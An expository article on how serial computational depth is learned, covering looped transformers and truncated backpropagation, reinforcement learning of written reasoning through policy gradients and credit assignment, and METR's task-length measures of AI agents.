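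The hierarchy in the first model mattered little. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), Ge, Liao and Poggio report that a version with only the fast module did about as well, which agrees with an analysis by the ARC foundation. They also found that learned stopping didn't help at test time, and they likened the one-step gradient to the training of diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image a little at a time. They questioned whether the model was truly recurrent or worked like a very deep ordinary network. For measuring serial depth, that distinction matters less than whether each loop builds on the result of the previous one.

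Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained both models alongside a non-recurrent network and their own improved looped model, which has 13.6 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Task | Non-recurrent | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
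| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 66.1 |

Looping made a large difference on Sudoku and mazes but a much smaller one on ARC. The ARC scores should also be interpreted with care, because training included the worked examples from the test tasks, in a thousand altered versions of each.

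The Game of Life is the most direct test of serial depth here. A fixed rule turns each grid of live and dead cells into the next, and the network must predict the grid after a given number of steps. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model did no better than the non-recurrent network, so looping alone wasn't enough. The improved model limited how far each update could move the state, controlled the update with a learned gate, and rescaled the state after every cycle. It scored almost the same, 65.8%, averaged over new starting patterns and over targets up to ten steps beyond those in training.

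Shakhvalieva and colleagues also varied the gradient horizon while keeping the forward loops fixed. The task was to fill in the missing operators in an arithmetic expression, given its result. The best setting for results outside the training range sent the gradient through six of the block's 12 runs and scored 71%. Another setting used a different six runs and scored 99.6% inside the training range but only 18% outside it. Full backpropagation wasn't the best setting, so a longer horizon isn't always an advantage. But this was one task with one random seed, and the test used larger results rather than longer expressions.

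### Looped language models

Puzzles let a network apply the same rule repeatedly, whereas language modelling requires many different operations. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) tested looping at a larger scale with Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model with the eight-layer layout described earlier. They trained it on 800 billion tokens with a random number of loops, 32 on average, and backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

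With worked examples in the prompt and written reasoning, Huginn solved 42% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems with 32 loops per token and none with one loop. It probably failed with one loop because its final layers had learned to decode states that had been through many loops, so the result doesn't show that each problem needed 32 steps.

Comparing Huginn with a non-recurrent twin is more informative. After training on 180 billion tokens of the same data, Huginn solved 10% of the problems and the twin solved 2%. But the twin ran the middle block only once per token, so it used much less computation. This shows that the loops helped, but not that they worked better than using that computation for a larger model.

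The useful number of loops depended on the task. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no examples, after about 20 with one example and after 32 with 25 to 50 examples. The model evidently needed more loops to combine information from the prompt, though reading more examples doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

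A looped design doesn't guarantee looped computation. In an earlier training run, the network learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so its predictions were equally good after one loop and after 32. Changes to the normalisation and a lower learning rate fixed this, and gradient descent found a deeper solution in the next run with almost the same architecture.

Ouro, a later family of looped models, has versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, which loop four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. In controlled experiments, the advantage came from using knowledge better rather than storing more of it. But *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that the headline results for both Huginn and Ouro come from comparisons with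 models trained on different data, so it is unclear how much looping contributed. It adds that most recent studies find that looped models perform worse than ordinary ones when both use the same amount of computation.

### How much of the gradient gets through

Merin (2026), in *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, measured the training signal in nine trained looped language models. If $g$ is the full gradient and $g_k$ the gradient from the last $k$ loops, the share lost is

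$$\frac{\lVert g-g_k\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

In Huginn, the error signal shrank by about 12% per loop, so it halved every five or six loops. Backpropagating through only the last four of 32 loops lost 62% of the gradient, and using the last eight, as in Huginn's training, lost 36%. In the smallest model of another family, Parcae, using the last eight lost about 20%. These percentages hardly changed when Merin doubled the number of loops from 32 to 64, because the added loops were too far from the output to contribute much. Even full backpropagation would therefore give these models a fairly short credit-assignment horizon.

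In Ouro, by contrast, the gradient signal grew as it passed back through the loops, and truncating backpropagation to two of its four loops lost 81% of the gradient. Looping therefore doesn't always make the signal fade. Merin also found that the lost share varied with the text and fell during further training, but couldn't show that it predicted how much truncation would harm learning.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, measured the effect on learning directly, in nearly 600 training runs with models of 58 to 919 million parameters. They varied the number of loops the model ran, $T$, separately from the number that the gradient crossed, $B$. For each combination, they estimated how many times larger the shared block would have to be in an ordinary model to reach the same loss. Their fitted formula is approximately

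$$g(T,B)=\exp\!\left[1.11\left(1-T^{-0.24}B^{-1.02}\right)\right]$$

| Loops run | Gradient crosses the last loop | Gradient crosses the last two | Gradient crosses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 2.80 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 2.94 |

Running 16 loops but training through only the last gives less benefit than running two and training through both. With a horizon of two, going from 2 to 16 loops raises the value from 1.91 to 2.29, so loops beyond the horizon help, but lengthening the horizon helps more. Even with full backpropagation, the benefit levels off at about three times the size of the block.

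Xiong and colleagues then compared two settings that took the same compute to train: four loops with a gradient through all four, and eight loops with a gradient through only two. The four-loop models had a lower loss at all five model sizes, although the difference shrank from 0.028 nats in the smallest to 0.009 in the largest. When model size could also vary, the best setting according to their formula was no looping, closely followed by two loops with a gradient through both.

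Truncation can still help if the number of loops is fixed in advance, because the computation it saves can go into more data or a larger model. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) found that truncation lowered the loss in such comparisons but also made each loop less valuable, probably because the early loops no longer received an accurate signal.

### When extra loops stop helping

Several models have gained little or nothing from running more loops than they did in training. In *dLoop* (2026), a language model was trained with up to three extra loops. It solved 79.2% of GSM8K problems with two extra loops, 78.2% with three, and no more with larger numbers. *LoopREG* (2026) describes an image generator that was trained with three loops and did best with five. In *RD-ViT* (2026), a network for labelling medical scans was trained with eight loops. It reached its best score after six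 and stayed there up to 16. The loop was designed to contract towards a fixed point, so the later loops repeated the same result.

Whether a loop settles is a good guide to how it behaves when it runs for more steps than in training. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (*Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, 2026) trained several small designs to run for 16 steps and tested them for up to 128. They measured whether nearby states moved closer together, stayed about as far apart or moved farther apart as the network ran.

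On Sudokus with more empty cells than any in training, their settling network solved 19% after 16 steps and 34% after more steps. Without a training penalty on the size of the final update, the network's states drifted apart and its score fell to 3%. On additions with unusually long carries, a network whose states neither settled nor drifted scored 95% after 32 steps but only 5% after 128.

A network can settle on a stable but wrong answer. A version without connections along the Sudoku's rows, columns and boxes settled even more strongly and solved no puzzles. The successful network had those connections built in, so gradient descent didn't have to discover which cells constrain each other. The 34% figure also counts any valid completion, and the puzzles often have several. Only about 6% matched the original solution.

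In the successful networks, a single step could also stretch a small difference more than fivefold in some directions, even though differences shrank over many steps. This resembles the matrix whose eigenvalues were all below 1 but whose products grew before they faded. Such a network can pass the result of one step to the next without weakening it and still settle eventually.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped language models settle into a repeating cycle, in which each loop goes through the same stages as an entire non-looped model. The cycle alone doesn't show whether each loop adds a step to a chain of reasoning or produces another version of the same answer.

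### Does the horizon limit the depth?

If a model is trained with gradients through only a few loops but keeps improving when run for many, its credit-assignment horizon doesn't strictly limit the depth of the computation it learns. The maze and graph networks are the clearest examples, and the Sokoban agents planned for more rounds than they usually had in training. But these networks learned from tasks with a particular structure.

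Suppose a looped network has to mark every square of a maze that someone can reach from the entrance. It can do this by repeatedly marking any open square next to a marked one. Each loop adds correct marks to the answer, so training still reinforces this rule when the gradient passes back through only the last loop. Once the network has learned the rule, it can apply it hundreds of times.

Now suppose the network is trained only to output whether the exit is reachable, and the exit is always far away. The last loop can affect the answer only if marks have already arrived next to the exit. They won't arrive until the rule works, and a gradient that crosses one loop gives no credit for moving them closer. Training would need a gradient that crosses more loops, or some mazes with a nearby exit.

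Most of the successes with short horizons resemble the first version. The maze networks learned from complete solutions, a Sudoku target gives the value of every cell, and the graph network had to classify every pair of points, including neighbours. The Game of Life examples vary in their number of steps, so the short ones train the network on the rule that the long ones repeat. On the star-shaped path puzzles, by contrast, models got no credit for a partly completed search and failed to learn the longer puzzles from final answers alone.

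A model may also need to run enough loops during training. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), extra loops at test time let transformers answer questions with more hops than any in training, but only if they had trained with more than four loops. The largest number of loops in training seemed to determine how far they could generalize to questions with more hops, and too many loops at test time made the answers worse. This is evidence that training depth sets a limit, but it doesn't show that the gradient horizon is the reason, because training with more loops also teaches a model to handle states that have been through more loops.

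Xiong and colleagues' experiments separate the two effects and suggest that the horizon matters more for ordinary text. But they measure average loss, which could hide a long computation on a few difficult tokens. Next-word prediction also has no single rule that improves the answer every time the network repeats it. A short horizon may therefore harm a language model much more than a maze solver, even when both run the same number of loops.

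## Does written reasoning trained by reinforcement learning escape the limit?

A language model that writes out its reasoning works much like a looped network. It runs the same layers again for every token, and the text carries results from one run to the next. Writing therefore adds serial depth without adding layers. Reinforcement learning can train long reasoning from its final result without sending a gradient back through every written step. However, the training signal gets noisier as the text gets longer.

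### How writing adds depth

As the filler-token experiments illustrated, a result inside the network can move only to higher layers unless the model writes it out, which feeds it back in at layer 1. A model with 80 layers that writes $n$ tokens before its answer can therefore run up to $80(n+1)$ layers in sequence, or about 80,000 for 1,000 tokens. Real reasoning falls well short of that limit because many tokens just complete a phrase.

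A model that writes down each slot number in the pointer task does one lookup per pass, so a chain of 1,000 pointers needs no more layers than a chain of one.

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. That is enough for a slot number, but the model would have to use many tokens to write out a half-finished plan. Later passes can also use attention to read the activations behind earlier tokens, but here too, only layers above the one that produced an activation can read it.

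Merrill and Sabharwal, who proved the limits on a single pass, also proved that written steps remove those limits. If the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem in P, including checking whether a list of if-then rules leads to a contradiction. As with their other constructions, the proof shows that suitable parameters exist but doesn't show that training will find them.

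### Learning the steps from text

During pretraining, the model learns to predict each token of existing text from the tokens before it. Suppose a textbook shows the working for the pointer task as 3, 7, 2, 9, 4, 6. Each number is a separate target with its own loss, and the model's input always contains the correct earlier numbers. To learn the last step, the model only needs to learn that slot 4 holds 6.

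The gradient from that last prediction can reach earlier positions through attention, but it never crosses more layers than the model has. No gradient has to travel back through all five lookups. Pretraining on worked solutions thus provides the supervised steps that, in theory, make long chains learnable.

This depends on someone having written the steps down. Published proofs leave out steps that readers can fill in, and they rarely include the failed attempts that came first. The model is also trained on other people's correct text, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

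### A gradient without a chain of Jacobians

Reinforcement learning addresses both problems by letting the model write its own solutions and rewarding the good ones. Let $x$ be the question and $y=(y_1,\ldots,y_n)$ the text that the model writes. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

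If the text earns a reward $R(y)$, the average reward is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

Changing the parameters changes how likely each text is, but not what reward it earns. The gradient of a probability equals the probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, which gives the policy gradient:

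$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Backpropagation through time multiplies the gradient by one Jacobian for every step it crosses. The policy gradient is instead a sum with one term per sampled token. The same reward multiplies every term, so the first of 10,000 tokens receives it as directly as the last. The preceding text is fixed within each term, so the gradient only has to pass back through the model's layers.

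The signal can still fade within those layers, but it doesn't fade with the length of the text. The reward doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can come from a program that checks the answer.

Training usually subtracts a baseline from the reward, which reduces the noise in the gradient without changing its average. GRPO, a common method for training language models to reason, has the model attempt each question several times and uses the average reward of those attempts as the baseline. If half of them succeed, each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5, before a rescaling step.

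### The price is noise

The formula gives the right direction on average, but a single attempt gives a poor estimate of it. Suppose a model makes $n$ choices between A and B, picking each with probability one half, and a single parameter controls the probability of A in all of them. Only the first choice affects the reward, which is 1 for A and −1 for B.

With a sigmoid controlling the choice, each A contributes +0.5 to the sum in the policy gradient and each B contributes −0.5. Once multiplied by the reward, the first choice's contribution is always +0.5, which correctly favours A. The other choices don't affect the reward, so each adds +0.5 or −0.5 at random, and together they produce noise with a typical size of $\sqrt{n-1}/2$.

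| | 10 choices | 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Useful part of the estimate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical size of the noise | 1.5 | 50 |
| Share of attempts that point the wrong way | 25% | 49% |
| Attempts needed to cut the noise to half the useful part | 36 | About 40,000 |
| For comparison, signal left after backpropagation at 0.9 per step | 0.35 | $10^{-458}$ |

The number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the length, which is far better than an exponential loss of signal. But each attempt is also longer, so the total amount of text grows with the square of the length. Here the total rises from 360 choices to about 400 million.

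Real text is less noisy than this, because most tokens are nearly certain given the ones before them. If the 9,999 irrelevant choices each had a 99% chance of going one way, the noise would shrink from 50 to about 10, and about 1,600 attempts would be enough.

Averaging can't help if every attempt earns the same reward. A model that gets each step right 99.99% of the time completes 10,000 steps without an error in 37% of attempts, so it has both successes and failures to learn from. At 99.9% per step, only about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. At 99%, practically no attempt succeeds. Reinforcement learning on final answers therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, or some easier problems to start with.

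### Training on the final answer alone

The best-known case of such training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. DeepSeek started with a pretrained model and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for following the required format. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its written reasoning also became much longer. DeepSeek-R1, the version most people used, is a less pure example because it was also trained on written solutions.

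*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 contest. A single reward can evidently train very long reasoning, even though GRPO assigns the same credit to every token. One reason is that the model started with 15.6% accuracy, so it already had successes to learn from. Many problems also require the same skills, so useful corrections recur while the noise tends to average out.

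Hu and colleagues found no increase in effective depth in models trained to imitate R1, so the extra reasoning steps seem to be in the written text rather than in the layers.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that all major general-purpose models were now trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. They noted major advances on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify.

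Credit assignment is harder for agents, which use tools and act over many turns. According to Zhang, their runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up for fixing software, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one bad command on the third turn, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as that command.

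### Giving credit to individual steps

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published up to July 2026, and 56 of them propose ways to distribute credit more precisely. Some train a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, which places the reward close to the action that earned it, but the grader can be wrong. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in full, 32 respond to the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

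Another approach is to return to an intermediate point and try something else:

1. Save the state of the run just before the action in question.
2. Continue from there several times with the original action, and record the average reward.
3. Continue from the same state several times with an alternative action.
4. Use the difference between the two averages as the credit for the original action.

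This isolates the effect of one action, but every comparison needs extra runs and requires restoring the true state. For a mathematics problem, the text so far is nearly the whole state. An agent may also have deleted a file or changed a database, so restoring the text is not enough.

Zhang shows that a text record can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent restarts a server in some runs but not others, depending on a fault that isn't in the record, and every run succeeds. Restarting may have saved the runs in which it happened, or it may have been unnecessary there and would have ruined the others. The record is the same in both cases, so no method that relies on it alone can tell them apart.

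### Trading noise for bias

Reinforcement learning can also reduce noise by learning to predict future reward. Temporal-difference methods do this by basing each prediction on the one for the next state instead of waiting for the final result. But any error in the later prediction passes into the earlier one, and these errors can build up over many steps.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) isolated this problem with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states, each with two actions. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One version of the learning method updated each estimate from the next state, while the other used the state 64 steps ahead.

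With 4,096 states, the one-step version passes its estimates through about 4,096 links and the other version through only 64. If every link added an error of 0.01, the errors would total about 41 and 0.64. Park and colleagues tested locks with 256 to 4,096 states and found that the one-step version's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions matched their immediate training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal.

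They found similar trouble in four difficult simulated robotics tasks, each with up to a billion recorded steps of training data. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and none made any progress on one that involved moving eight cubes. Making the network up to 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

Shortening the horizon helped more. Park and colleagues based value estimates on several future steps and split the decision between two networks, one that chose a nearby subgoal and another that chose the actions to reach it. Only methods that combined both made real progress on all four tasks, and even those methods didn't master every task.

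These robotics results show that reinforcement learning can fail on long horizons even with abundant data. But the failure came from accumulated bias, in agents that learned from fixed recordings. A policy gradient that uses the actual final reward avoids this bias but is noisy. We therefore can't infer from the robotics results how long a language model's reasoning can become before outcome-only training fails.

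### New abilities or better selection?

A policy gradient can only reinforce text the model has produced. Some researchers therefore argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already write, rather than teaching it to reason.

Yue and colleagues gave evidence for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many attempts, up to 256 on some tests.

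Suppose a base model solves each problem in 1% of its attempts. Given 256 attempts at each, it will solve about 92% of the problems at least once. A trained model that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest stays at 80% however many attempts it gets. The trained model is far more useful, but it has lost some of the base model's variety.

With so many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. The contest's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find a given answer within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the solutions and found valid reasoning for most of the difficult problems they examined, so guessing probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

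*ProRL* (2025) reports a contrary result from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed in every attempt. Longer and more varied training may therefore produce solutions that sampling from the starting model doesn't find. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning would achieve with a model that had only been pretrained.

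The distinction between selection and new ability also becomes less clear in a long chain. If a model chooses the right step half the time, it will complete 20 steps in about one attempt in a million. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it will complete all 20 in 36% of attempts. Training has only made the model more likely to choose steps it could already produce, but it can now solve problems it would almost never have solved before.

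This second effect matters more to the argument about gradient descent than whether each step is new. A model that learns to select the right step reliably has learned to assemble long chains, which training can't do according to the argument. The selection view suggests a different limit, since outcome-only training may never teach a model a kind of step it has no real chance of trying.

### How far can a model carry a chain?

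Small improvements in reliability can greatly extend the chain that a model completes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the relationship for a model that gets each step right with a constant probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake. The length at which its chance of success falls to $s$ is

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A chain with a 50% chance of success can be 69 steps long at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each increase in accuracy is less than one percentage point but makes the chain about ten times as long.

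Sinha and colleagues gave models a table that paired common words with numbers from −99 to 99, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The task requires only accurate lookups and additions, with no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers measured the longest list each model could add up in one response with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model | Written reasoning | Longest list |
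|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 | No | 6 or fewer |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 120 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 432 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 2,176 |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are the most informative pair because they have the same architecture. V3 couldn't complete even four additions without written reasoning. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

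The test measures reliability better than it measures serial depth, because a network using a shortcut like the one in the pointer task needs only 12 dependent rounds to add 2,176 numbers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task can in theory run in parallel. The models without written reasoning evidently hadn't learned to add more than a few numbers this way.

A second experiment gave the models one word per turn and asked for the running total each time, again without written reasoning. Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, although the formula assumes it does not.

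Sinha and colleagues traced part of this decline to the models' earlier mistakes. They edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the previous answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but errors in the history made them worse too. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue text in the same manner, including text full of mistakes.

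Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. But they also worked out each new turn without referring to their previous answers, which could also explain the result, since removing the history helped models without written reasoning too. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

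### How long are the tasks that agents complete?

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their progress by how long the tasks they can complete take human experts. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had.

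On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

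These figures don't measure serial depth. If a person takes five seconds to follow each pointer in a table, a chain of 10,000 pointers will take almost 14 hours. An agent can write a short program that follows the chain in a fraction of a second. The task has great serial depth, but the computer performs nearly all the dependent steps, and the network performs only those needed to write the program. Other tasks take people a long time because they involve a lot of reading or typing, much of which a transformer can process in parallel.

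METR excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem. Such tasks probably require many dependent steps, but METR measures their length by how long people take and doesn't count the steps.

Task length also doesn't show how far back the training signal reached. An agent trained on one-hour tasks might complete a 16-hour one by repeating the same cycle of testing and repair, using notes and files to keep the results. And an agent trained on very long runs might have learned little from the early actions in them because the reward was too noisy. We also can't infer the length of an agent's run from human working time, since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on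 tasks they complete.

Comparing these models with ones that answer at once gives a better idea of how much written reasoning matters. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends Greenblatt's work to 43 sets of test questions. It finds that models such as GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning, have a 50% horizon of about three minutes, which has doubled roughly every year since 2019. METR's horizons run to hours and have grown much faster. Written reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap, because the tasks differ and METR's agents also use tools.

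In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus warns against reading too much into METR's graph. He argues that much of the recent improvement probably came from code interpreters, verification and other software around the model, and he considers a 50% success rate a low bar. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because all of them can be scored automatically and none involves working with other agents.

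Figures from inside AI companies suggest that ordinary work is harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tasks, the equivalent figure for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Part of the gap arises because experts who know a project work much faster than the contractors whom METR times.

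METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because success is hard to define or slow to confirm. A policy gradient can carry a reward back to the first token of a very long text, but setting that reward requires a way to judge the text.
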